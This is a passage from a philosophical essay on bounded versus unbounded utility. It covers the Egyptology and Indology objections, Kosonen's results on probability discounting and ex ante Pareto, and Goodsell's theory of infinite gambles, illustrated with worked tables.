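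*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends bounded utilities mainly by introspection. When its author tries to imagine an ideal world, each improvement seems to bring it closer to an optimum. If the author's utility were unbounded, there would always be another change that made the world better by a similar amount.

Introspection of this kind is weak evidence for a bound. The agent whose later rounds are worth a half, a third and a quarter of the first would also notice that each one adds less. To find out that her utility is unbounded, she would have to consider thousands or millions of further rounds at a time. And if Arrow and Savage were right that only gambles give cardinal utility a meaning, she can't settle which gambles she should accept by judging how much better an imagined world seems.

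### How an agent's past can affect her gambles

If later years matter less because of the years before them, what an agent should do now may depend on how long she has already lived. This is a version of the Egyptology objection, which philosophers first raised against the view that we should maximize the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* extends the objection to bounded utility.

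Suppose an agent has utility v(n) = n/(n + 1), where n includes both the years she has already lived and those to come. She can have 1,000 more years for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives her 3,000 more years on heads and immediate death on tails. She will choose the toss only if she has already lived more than 2,999 years. The table compares her with three other agents who also count their past years.

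| Years already lived | n/(n + 1) | Logarithm of n | n | 1 − exp(−n/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Certain years | Certain years | Toss | Certain years |
| 2,000 | Certain years | Toss | Toss | Certain years |
| 9,000 | Toss | Toss | Toss | Certain years |

Greene asks us to imagine someone who knows that she has lived a very long time but not how long, because her memories have faded. If the agent with v is such a person, she does not know which row of the table applies to her. Suppose she has lived either 1,000 or 9,000 years. She should take the toss only if she is at least 97.8 percent sure that she has lived 9,000, so she has a reason to look for her old diaries before she decides. This seems odd, since neither option can change how long she has already lived.

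The agent with logarithmic utility has the same problem, although her utility is unbounded. (Since she counts past years, immediate death no longer has a utility of minus infinity for her.) So the objection applies to many utility functions that are not linear in years, whether or not they are bounded.

This dependence on the past is also not very troubling for an agent who cares only about her own life. We don't think it absurd that a rich woman accepts a bet that a poor woman would refuse, and it is no more absurd for someone who has already had 9,000 good years to risk the next 1,000. The dependence is harder to defend if she has forgotten those years and, as Greene suggests, forgetting makes everything fresh again. It is harder still if her utility measures how well the world goes, because then the past lives are other people's.

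Her past also makes little difference when the stakes are small. If she can either have one more year for certain or toss a coin for three more years or none, she takes the toss as long as she has lived more than two years, so she chooses the same way at 1,000 as at 9,000. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* similarly suggests that the objection may matter less when we add only a little value at a time.

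She could try to avoid the objection by counting only her future years, but her plans would then be unstable. Suppose she considers today what to do if someone offers her the same choice in 9,000 years. Both options include the 9,000 years in between, so she plans to take the toss. When the time comes, those years are past and no longer count, so she chooses the 1,000 certain years.

The agent with the exponential function has neither problem. If she has already lived b years and will live n more, her utility falls short of the bound by

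exp(−(b + n)/50) = exp(−b/50) · exp(−n/50).

Her past multiplies the shortfall of every option by the same factor, so it cannot change which option is best. This is still true if she doesn't know how long she has lived, as long as that length is independent of the gamble. Among bounded utilities that always increase with years of life, only this exponential form keeps an agent's choices from ever depending on a known past.

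Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, uses a function of the same kind, −2^(−n), but points out that it causes trouble when outcomes can also be bad. Suppose a year of misery counts as minus one year. The agent with the exponential function is averse to risk among good outcomes, and if a fixed background can't affect her choices, she must be equally averse to it among bad ones. Each further year of misery must therefore matter more than the last. A thousand years of misery has a utility of 1 − exp(20), or about −485 million, while no happy life has a utility above 1. She would rather die now than accept a happy life of any length with a one-in-100-million risk of a thousand years of misery instead.

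Her utility is bounded above but not below. If she also wants a lower bound, so that tiny risks of terrible outcomes don't control her choices, her choices will sometimes depend on her past.

### Learning about ancient civilizations

Background Independence is Wilkinson's name for the principle that a fixed background should never change a ranking. An agent could accept this principle and still refuse to trade a sure gain for a tiny chance of an enormous one. But Wilkinson argues that her uncertainty about the past can then affect her choices, even though no particular fact about the past would.

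Suppose an agent can either add a modest value v to the world for certain or take a tiny chance of adding an enormous value V. The sure gain raises the world's total value to a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short by v or less. The gamble has a small chance of raising it to that level from much further below. If the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the past contains, she will think it very unlikely that the total is just short of any given level. The gamble can then be at least as likely as the sure gain to bring the total to each level, and more likely for some levels. By the widely accepted principle of stochastic dominance, this makes the gamble better.

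But suppose she would judge the gamble no better than the sure gain whatever she learned about the past. She could then spend years studying the ancient Indus Valley civilization, knowing all along that she would end up changing her mind. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and finds this behavior even more absurd than that in the Egyptology Objection.

An agent who maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility function avoids the Indology Objection because the other objection applies to her. She evaluates each option by averaging over the pasts she thinks possible, so if the gamble is better overall, it must be better given at least one of those pasts.

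Russell shows that the Indology Objection also threatens the view Wilkinson defends. The objection relies on Negative Reflection, Russell's name for the principle that if one option is not better than another given each possible answer to some question, it is not better overall. Someone with unbounded utility violates this principle for the same reason Lin did when she set out to exchange her St. Petersburg ticket. If ticket Y is for a separate play of the game with slightly larger prizes than ticket X, Y is better by stochastic dominance. Yet given any result of Y, such a person would rather have X.

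So if we accept stochastic dominance, Negative Reflection is a reason to reject unbounded utility. Russell thinks the reflection principles have much in their favor. A positive version of the principle, together with other standard axioms, leads to maximizing the expectation of a bounded utility function.

### Value nearby and far away

An agent with bounded utility must then choose between Background Independence and Russell's Compensation, which requires that enough improvement in one part of the world can always make up for a loss in another. This is the earlier compensation premise, applied to near and far places instead of years and money. Russell's two models resemble two of the agents described earlier.

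In one model, utility is the sum of a bounded function for nearby value and a bounded function for distant value. Distant events never affect choices about nearby ones. But once a distant galaxy is good enough, no further improvement there can make up for a large loss nearby, just as the agent with 50 years of life would choose her first million dollars over any number of further years. In the other model, utility is a bounded function of the two values added together, like the exponential function of years and money. Enough value in one place can always make up for a loss in the other, but distant events can affect choices about nearby ones.

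Beckstead and Thomas use this kind of dependence to argue against timidity. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters, and compare two nearby options, X and Y. In the table, a distant galaxy that neither option can affect happens to contain 1,000 happy lives in exactly the cases where X succeeds.

| | Probability 90% | Probability 1% | Probability 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
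| Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| X and distant galaxy | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y and distant galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

X is clearly better than Y if we ignore the galaxy. If we include it, we must choose between a 90 percent chance of 1,001,000 lives and a 91 percent chance of 1,000. Someone timid enough to prefer the 91 percent chance would change her mind about X and Y because of lives she cannot affect. To prevent this, we might adopt what Russell calls Separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes their ranking. But if we always prefer a slightly smaller chance of far more lives, a series of such exchanges leads to recklessness.

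Russell replies that someone who simply counts lives cannot accept Separability either. Let W be a St. Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on when a coin first lands heads. We also toss a bonus coin and define two more lotteries, X and Y.

| | Bonus heads, first toss | Bonus heads, second toss | Bonus tails, first toss | Bonus tails, second toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
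| W | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| W in both places | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

X creates one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8, and so on. W creates one more life than X at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance. For the same reason, W is better than Y. If W replaces X nearby and Y far away, Separability implies that each replacement improves the world. But in every case the total number of lives is the same before and after the two replacements, so the world cannot have improved.

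So for anyone who simply counts lives and accepts stochastic dominance, distant events sometimes matter, whether her utility is bounded or not. But only an agent with unbounded utility can keep distant events from mattering in all finite cases, by valuing each life equally. Russell considers limiting Separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which would rescue Beckstead and Thomas's argument, but finds it hard to see what would justify the limited principle without also justifying the full one.

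Russell does not know which view is true and thinks every consistent option is very strange. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that one can defend the premises of an Egyptology argument despite Russell's and Goodsell's objections. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also defends recklessness, arguing that the intuitions against giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one are untenable.

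Most of this debate is about which prospects are morally better. Even if the value of the world cannot depend on ancient Egypt in a certain way, it takes a separate argument to show that a person would be irrational if her preferences about her own life depended on her past. The comparison with the rich and poor women suggests that she would not be irrational.

### Whether the bound is arbitrary

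A critic of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* poses a dilemma about where the bound on utility lies. If it is low enough to matter in practice, the agent seems insensitive to scale, like someone who would give no more to save a million people than to save a thousand. If it is enormously high, bounded utility is no different in practice from unbounded utility. The post's author replies that the bound is very high, above any future they hope for but not wildly so, and that the post was never meant to be practical.

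On the view that a utility function only records preferences, the question is partly confused. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so the bound is meaningful only in comparison with the agent's other utilities. For instance, the agent with the exponential function will not give up 50 certain years for less than a 63.2 percent chance of a longer life, however long. If we replace the 50 in her function with a billion, that threshold falls to about one in 20 million.

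Either figure is arbitrary only in the way that other preferences are. Nobody thinks that an agent must justify valuing a year at $20,000 rather than $21,000, and she need not justify the location of her bound either. We can object that she undervalues long lives, but then we are criticizing what she wants, not her consistency.

A very high bound can also make a practical difference if someone offers the agent a gamble like the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^k years of life. If her exponential function has a billion in place of 50, she treats ordinary gambles over a few decades almost as if her utility were linear in years. But the game is worth only about thirty years to her, whereas with linear utility it would be worth more than any finite lifespan.

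The charge is more serious if utility is supposed to measure how good a life is, independently of anyone's preferences. Avoiding problems with tiny probabilities is then not enough to justify a bound. Another reader of the post asks for an independent reason why further happy days or happy lives should add less and less. Williams offered one for days, but a reason for lives is harder to find, since a new person doesn't find life any duller because many others have already lived.

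An agent who gets close to her bound need not suffer the "utility death" that the critic also predicts, in which she cares less and less about every new thing until nothing moves her. The critic confuses small numbers with weak motivation. As the agent with the exponential function ages, the utility she can gain and the utility she can lose shrink by the same proportion, so she chooses between her options just as she did when she was young. She also still values a year at $20,000.

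But the prediction is partly right about the agent with additive utility, whose utility for n years is 1 − 2^(−n/50) and for m dollars is m/(m + 1,000,000). If she is sure of 500 years and has no money, all further years together would add less than 1/1,024 to her utility. She still prefers a longer life, but so weakly that she would rather have $978 than any extension of it.

### Bounded utility and other people

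Bounded utilities raise a problem for moral theories that count everyone's well-being equally, though a single person can avoid it. *Bounded Utilities and Ex Ante Pareto* (Kosonen 2022) considers the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, and that we should rank gambles by the expectation of a bounded function of that total. This view conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

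One of Kosonen's examples has two possible states. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose a fair coin determines the state and well-being is measured in years of happy life. Alice's own utility for x years of her life and the bounded function for x total years are both 1 − exp(−x/50). Alice can have 50 years for certain, or a gamble that gives her 100 years on heads and 40 on tails. The gamble is better for her because its expected utility for her is 0.708, compared with 0.632 for the 50 years.

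Now add two other people who will each have 50 happy years if the coin lands heads and lives of neutral value if it lands tails, whatever Alice does.

| | Total years on heads | Total years on tails | Expected social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the 50 years | 150 | 50 | 0.791 |
| Alice takes the gamble | 200 | 40 | 0.766 |

The gamble is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else, but the theory ranks it as worse overall. On heads, the other people bring the total close to the bound, so Alice's extra 50 years add little. On tails, the other people add nothing to the total, so her loss of ten years counts in full.

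Kosonen proves that no choice of utility function for Alice removes the problem. The proof compares no change with a fair gamble in which Alice gains or loses a fixed amount of well-being. If society ranked the gamble at least as high as no change however well off everyone else was, each equal increase in total well-being would add at least as much social utility as the one before, so social utility would have no upper bound. If society always ranked no change at least as high as the gamble, social utility would have no lower bound, by the same reasoning in reverse. So if social utility has both bounds, society's ranking must depend on how well off other people are. Alice's ranking of the two options for herself does not, so the two rankings conflict in some cases.

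This is closely related to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's good and the overall good both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and ex ante Pareto holds, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, this sum can exceed any bound, even if each person's utility is bounded. Kosonen notes that averaging individual utilities would avoid this, but that average utilitarianism has other implausible implications. It can imply that adding people with bad lives is better than adding people with good ones.

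None of this requires a person's utility for her own years and money to be unbounded. When we consider only her preferences about her own life, her ranking can't override anyone else's interests. We could, however, treat the periods of her life like separate people. Broome proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem for times, which assumes that if two options are equally good for a person at every time, they are equally good for her overall.

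But this assumption is much less compelling than ex ante Pareto. Suppose an agent can choose between two coin tosses. One makes both of her next two decades happy on heads and neither on tails. The other makes only the first decade happy on heads and only the second on tails. Each decade has an even chance of being happy under either toss, so she violates the assumption if she prefers the other toss because it guarantees her one happy decade. That guarantee goes to the agent herself, whereas if the tosses determined the happiness of two people instead of two decades, her preference would favor neither person, since each would have the same chance either way.

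## Keeping the preferences and changing the decision rule

An agent who ranks gambles by the expectation of a real-valued utility function, as assumed so far, cannot accept the risk premise and still refuse to give up 80 certain years for a 1 in 23,000 chance of a longer life. To do both, she needs a different decision rule.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the St. Petersburg problem, wanted to solve it by ignoring very improbable cases. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls the simplest version of this idea Naive Discounting. The agent chooses a probability threshold and ignores every outcome below it. She scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, then maximizes expected utility as usual.

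Kosonen reports three thresholds from the literature. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore a risk that small. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who has recently defended discounting, suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks individuals can choose their own threshold, within reason.

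The table shows how these thresholds apply to the agent with u(n) = n. We first offer her a series of exchanges, each of which would give her a much longer life but carries a 1 percent risk of immediate death. We then offer her the game that pays 2^k years if a coin first lands heads on toss k.

| Threshold | Exchanges she accepts | Value of the game to her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 916 | 13 years |
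| 1 in 144,768 | 1,182 | 17 years |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | 3,505 | 50 years |

With Buffon's threshold, 916 exchanges leave her with a 1 in 9,958 chance of survival. Another would lower it to 1 in 10,058, which she counts as zero, so she refuses however long a life it offers. In Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma, she is timid at the threshold. But if she were certain of the lifespan she already stands to win, she would accept the same 1 percent risk for the same extension. She therefore satisfies the risk premise while refusing gambles whose chance of success falls below the threshold.

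This combination violates the independence axiom, which implies that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change her preference. Pruss (2017), in *Natural Law decision theory*, defends discounting and accepts this consequence in a discussion with a reader of the post. Pruss had claimed that for any N, a 95.9 percent chance of 2^N years of bliss is better than a 96 percent chance of N years. The reader replied that repeating this step leads to the long shots that Pruss rejects. Pruss answered that a certainty of A might be exactly as good as a probability p of B, while a probability p of A is better than a probability p² of B, because p² might be negligible when p is not.

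Whether the agent's utility is still unbounded then depends on how we measure it. Suppose we set the utility of 1 year at 0 and that of 2 years at 1, as before, and offer her a gamble that gives a million years with probability p and 1 year otherwise. We look for the p that makes the gamble exactly as good to her as 2 certain years. If she maximized expected utility, p would be 1 in 999,999. With Buffon's threshold, she takes the gamble if p is at least 1 in 10,000 and refuses it otherwise, so her utility for a million years, or for any longer life, appears to be 10,000.

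But we can also measure her utility in two steps. She is indifferent between 2 years and a 1 in 999 chance of 1,000 years, and between 1,000 years and a 1 in 1,001 chance of a million, with 1 year otherwise in both cases. Multiplying 999 by 1,001 makes the gain from 1 year to a million worth 999,999 times the gain from 1 year to 2. Enough steps of this kind take her utility past any finite number, so her utility function is unbounded, but she would not give up her life for an arbitrarily small chance of anything.

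Discounting still allows some choices that seem reckless. As Kosonen points out, a chance just above the threshold can still outweigh any certain good, and staking everything on that chance hardly seems more sensible than staking it on a slightly smaller one. With Buffon's threshold, the agent gives up her certain years for a 1 in 9,958 chance.

Pruss worries more about what could make one threshold correct. An hour in an uncomfortable chair is not worth a 1 in 10^1000 chance of any finite length of bliss, but it would be irrational to refuse the hour for a 45 percent chance of 1,000 years of bliss. Any exact line between the two looks as arbitrary as a constant in the laws of physics, and a vague line raises the same question about why it is vague in that particular way. Pruss proposes that human nature determines the threshold, so other kinds of rational beings could have a different one.

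### Dividing the outcomes

Naive Discounting also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. Suppose an agent will die on one of the next 36,500 days, and each day is equally likely. If each date of death is a separate outcome, its probability is below 1 in 10,000, so under Buffon's threshold she ignores every possible outcome. Under Monton's threshold, she could treat each day as a separate outcome, but not each microsecond, because a century contains more than 3 quadrillion microseconds.

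Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them. This helps someone who does not care about the exact day, but it helps little if the agent always wants more, since she prefers any later date to an earlier one.

Naive Discounting also makes her indifferent between getting nothing and getting a free 1 in 20,000 chance of a million dollars, even though the chance cannot leave her worse off and might leave her better off. She could use improbable outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this fails in more complicated cases.

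Tail Discounting avoids both problems. The agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and scales up the remaining probabilities. When her date of death is uncertain, she ignores fewer than four days at each end of the century and counts all the others. She also stops after 916 exchanges, because with any more, her whole chance of survival would fall within the slice she removes.

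### Exploitation in two steps

Tail Discounting still violates independence, and Kosonen describes how someone could exploit this. Suppose the agent values each dollar equally and has a threshold of 1 percent. She holds a gamble that pays $1 with probability 98 percent. Otherwise it gives her a fair coin toss that pays $1 on heads and costs her $1,000,000 on tails. If she reaches the toss, she may give it up and receive nothing before the coin lands.

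| | Probability 98% | Probability 1% | Probability 1% | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the toss | $1 | $1 | −$1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| She exchanges the toss | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0.99 |

At the start, the probability of losing the million is only 1 percent, so she ignores it and prefers to keep the toss. But she foresees that if she reaches the toss, that probability will be 50 percent and she will exchange the toss. She is therefore willing to pay half a cent now to give up the right to exchange. She could have had the same gamble for free by refusing to pay and then keeping the toss, so paying leaves her half a cent poorer than necessary whatever happens. The size of the possible loss makes no difference to this reasoning.

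She could avoid paying if she were able to make a plan and stick to it. But if she reached the toss, the plan would require her to accept an even chance of losing a million dollars for an even chance of winning one. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view could recommend that.

Ignored risks can also accumulate. With Buffon's threshold, an agent would accept a 1 in 20,000 risk of immediate death for a dollar. If she did so 20,000 times, she would probably die. In reply to a related objection, Monton and the philosopher N. J. J. Smith say that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. This would help with the repeated risks, but Kosonen notes that it doesn't help with the coin toss, where the two choices differ.

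An agent who discounts is therefore easier to exploit than one who maximizes the expectation of an unbounded utility function. Two choices and a few outcomes are enough to exploit the agent who discounts, whereas a Dutch book against unbounded utility needs infinitely many bets or outcomes.

### Utilities that are not real numbers

Another option is to keep comparing expectations but to use pairs of real numbers as utilities instead of single numbers. This suits an agent who would not accept any risk of losing a year of life, however small, for any sum of money. Living n years with m dollars has utility (n, m). To compare two gambles, she first compares their expected years, and she considers their expected dollars only if the years are tied. If she is sure of 50 years, she will refuse a billion dollars that comes with a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing a year, because her expected years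 would fall slightly below 50.

We can also combine the pair into a single value, ωn + m, where ω is greater than every real number. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a year then lowers her expected value by ω/10^12, which is still more than any number of dollars could make up for. Unlike real-valued utilities, these values can represent the absolute priority of years over money even if lifespan varies continuously.

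She satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. She prefers 50 years with a million dollars to 50 years with nothing, and 50 years with nothing to 49 years with a million dollars. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst of these to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any positive chance of 49 years makes the mixture worse than 50 years with nothing, and without that chance the mixture is better.

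In one sense, her utility for years is more than unbounded, because one further year is worth more than any finite multiple of the value of a million dollars. But if we set money aside and use the value of 50 years as the unit, every lifespan has a finite utility, and these utilities may or may not be bounded. If her utility is the pair (n, m), they are unbounded, and she would stake her life on a one-in-a-million chance of a long enough extension. If it is the pair (n/(n + 1), m/(m + 1,000,000)), they are bounded, and she would refuse. With either pair, she always wants more years and more money and would not risk a year for any sum, so we can't infer from her refusal to trade life for money how she would gamble with life for more life.

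Such an agent would be hard to recognize in practice. Almost every way of earning money changes a person's expected lifespan slightly, for example because she has to cross the street. Her options would rarely give her exactly the same expected lifespan, so money would hardly ever affect her choices.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* proposes a theory in which one value counts as greater than another only if the difference is more than an infinitesimal fraction of the larger value. The theory gives up independence as well as continuity. For example, a person may be indifferent between two lotteries for a trip to Hawaii, even though one offers the losers a free magazine. But the theory does not work for an agent who always wants more and values life infinitely more than money. The difference between 50ω + 1,000,000 and 50ω is an infinitesimal fraction of either, so she would not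 care whether she had the million.

### Goodsell's theory of unbounded utility

Goodsell keeps real-valued utilities and lets them be unbounded, but doubts that every gamble with an expected utility should be ranked by it. Part of the case for unbounded utility is an argument from McGee, which also applies to the agent with the exponential utility function. Suppose she can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her 50 years and a day on heads and 600 years on tails. The second gives her 50 years on heads and 60,000 years on tails. She takes the first, because the extra day adds more to her utility than all the years after the 600th.

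Any agent with bounded utility who always prefers a longer life will make some choice like this, and Goodsell finds such choices ridiculous. The agent cannot defend her choice as a refusal to gamble on tiny probabilities, because the example involves none. She can still say that very late years matter little to her, as she could when she refused small risks of death.

Goodsell then asks which principles for infinite gambles are compatible with unbounded utility, and keeps most of the usual ones:

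- The agent's ranking of all gambles is complete and transitive, and it includes gambles with infinitely many outcomes.
- The sure-thing principle holds when we divide the possibilities into finitely many events.
- Stochastic dominance holds: if one gamble is at least as likely as another to give her something better than any given outcome, it is at least as good. If it is also more likely to do so for some outcome, it is better.

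If every outcome has a real-valued utility, these principles imply that she ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. Goodsell gives up the sure-thing principle for infinitely many events and proves that the remaining principles are consistent.

Comparing two St. Petersburg games shows why the infinite principle must be rejected. In the early game, the agent with u(n) = n gets 2^k years if a coin first lands heads on toss k. The late game has the same rules but ignores the first toss and counts from the second. The table groups the possibilities by when heads first comes up after the first toss.

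| First heads after toss 1 | Late game | Early game if toss 1 is heads | Early game if toss 1 is tails | Average of early game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Toss 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Toss 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| Toss 5 | 16 | 2 | 32 | 17 |

In every row, the early game is better by one year on average, so the infinite sure-thing principle ranks it higher. But both games give 2 years with probability 1/2, 4 years with probability 1/4, and so on, so by stochastic dominance they are equally good. Goodsell accepts that they are equally good. The agent must then be indifferent between the games, even though she knows she would prefer the early one once she learned which row she was in.

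Goodsell discusses a rival approach, from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, that gives up stochastic dominance instead. They treat the difference between two gambles as itself a gamble, so two gambles with the same prizes and the same probabilities may not be equally good. A stronger version of their idea would imply the finite sure-thing principle and several other principles that Goodsell otherwise has to assume or leave out. Goodsell still thinks this probably doesn't justify giving up stochastic dominance.

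On Goodsell's theory, the agent has unbounded utility in the original sense and would risk her life for any chance, however small, of a long enough life. But not every gamble has a real-number value for her. Her always-more preference does not force her to have unbounded utility, since Goodsell assumes it as a separate axiom.

### Comparing gambles that have no expected utility

Stochastic dominance settles many comparisons that expected utility cannot. For instance, if we add a year to every prize in the St. Petersburg game, the new game is better, although both have infinite expected utility.

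To prove that the principles are consistent, Goodsell constructs a ranking that satisfies them. We cap the utilities of both gambles at some number, above and below, and compare their expectations. If one gamble's expectation is at least as high as the other's at every cap from some point on, that gamble is at least as good overall. With a cap of 1,024 years, the St. Petersburg game has an expectation of 11 years and the game with the extra year has one of 11.998. With a cap of about a million, the expectations are 21 and just under 22. The game with the extra year stays ahead as the cap rises, and the expectations of both games eventually exceed any certain lifespan. For some other pairs, the order keeps switching however high the cap rises, so Goodsell uses another mathematical device to complete the ranking.

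Goodsell does not claim that the constructed ranking is the correct way to compare gambles. The ranking differs from expected utility even in some cases where expected utility is finite. For example, a game that pays k years if the first heads comes on toss k has an expected value of two years, but every capped version is worth less, so the constructed ranking places the game below two certain years. Another ranking that satisfies the same principles ranks the two equally.

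Most theorists would take this as a reason to add expected utility as a further axiom, but Goodsell is more suspicious of it. The finite sure-thing principle lets us add up the contributions of a gamble's outcomes one at a time, which is enough if there are finitely many. The natural justification for adding up infinitely many at once would be the infinite version of the principle, which Goodsell has already rejected.

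The principles leave even more open when outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent values each dollar equally, and a gamble makes her gain or lose $2 with probability 1/4 each, gain or lose $4 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. If we cap gains and losses at the same amount, the gamble is worth nothing. If we let the cap on losses rise much faster than the cap on gains, the gamble is worse than losing any finite sum. If we let the cap on gains rise much faster, it is better than winning any finite sum. All three rankings satisfy Goodsell's principles. The gamble would be exactly as good as no change if we added the principle that reversing every gain and loss in two gambles reverses their order. Goodsell finds this principle plausible and shows that it is consistent with the others, but it does not follow from them.
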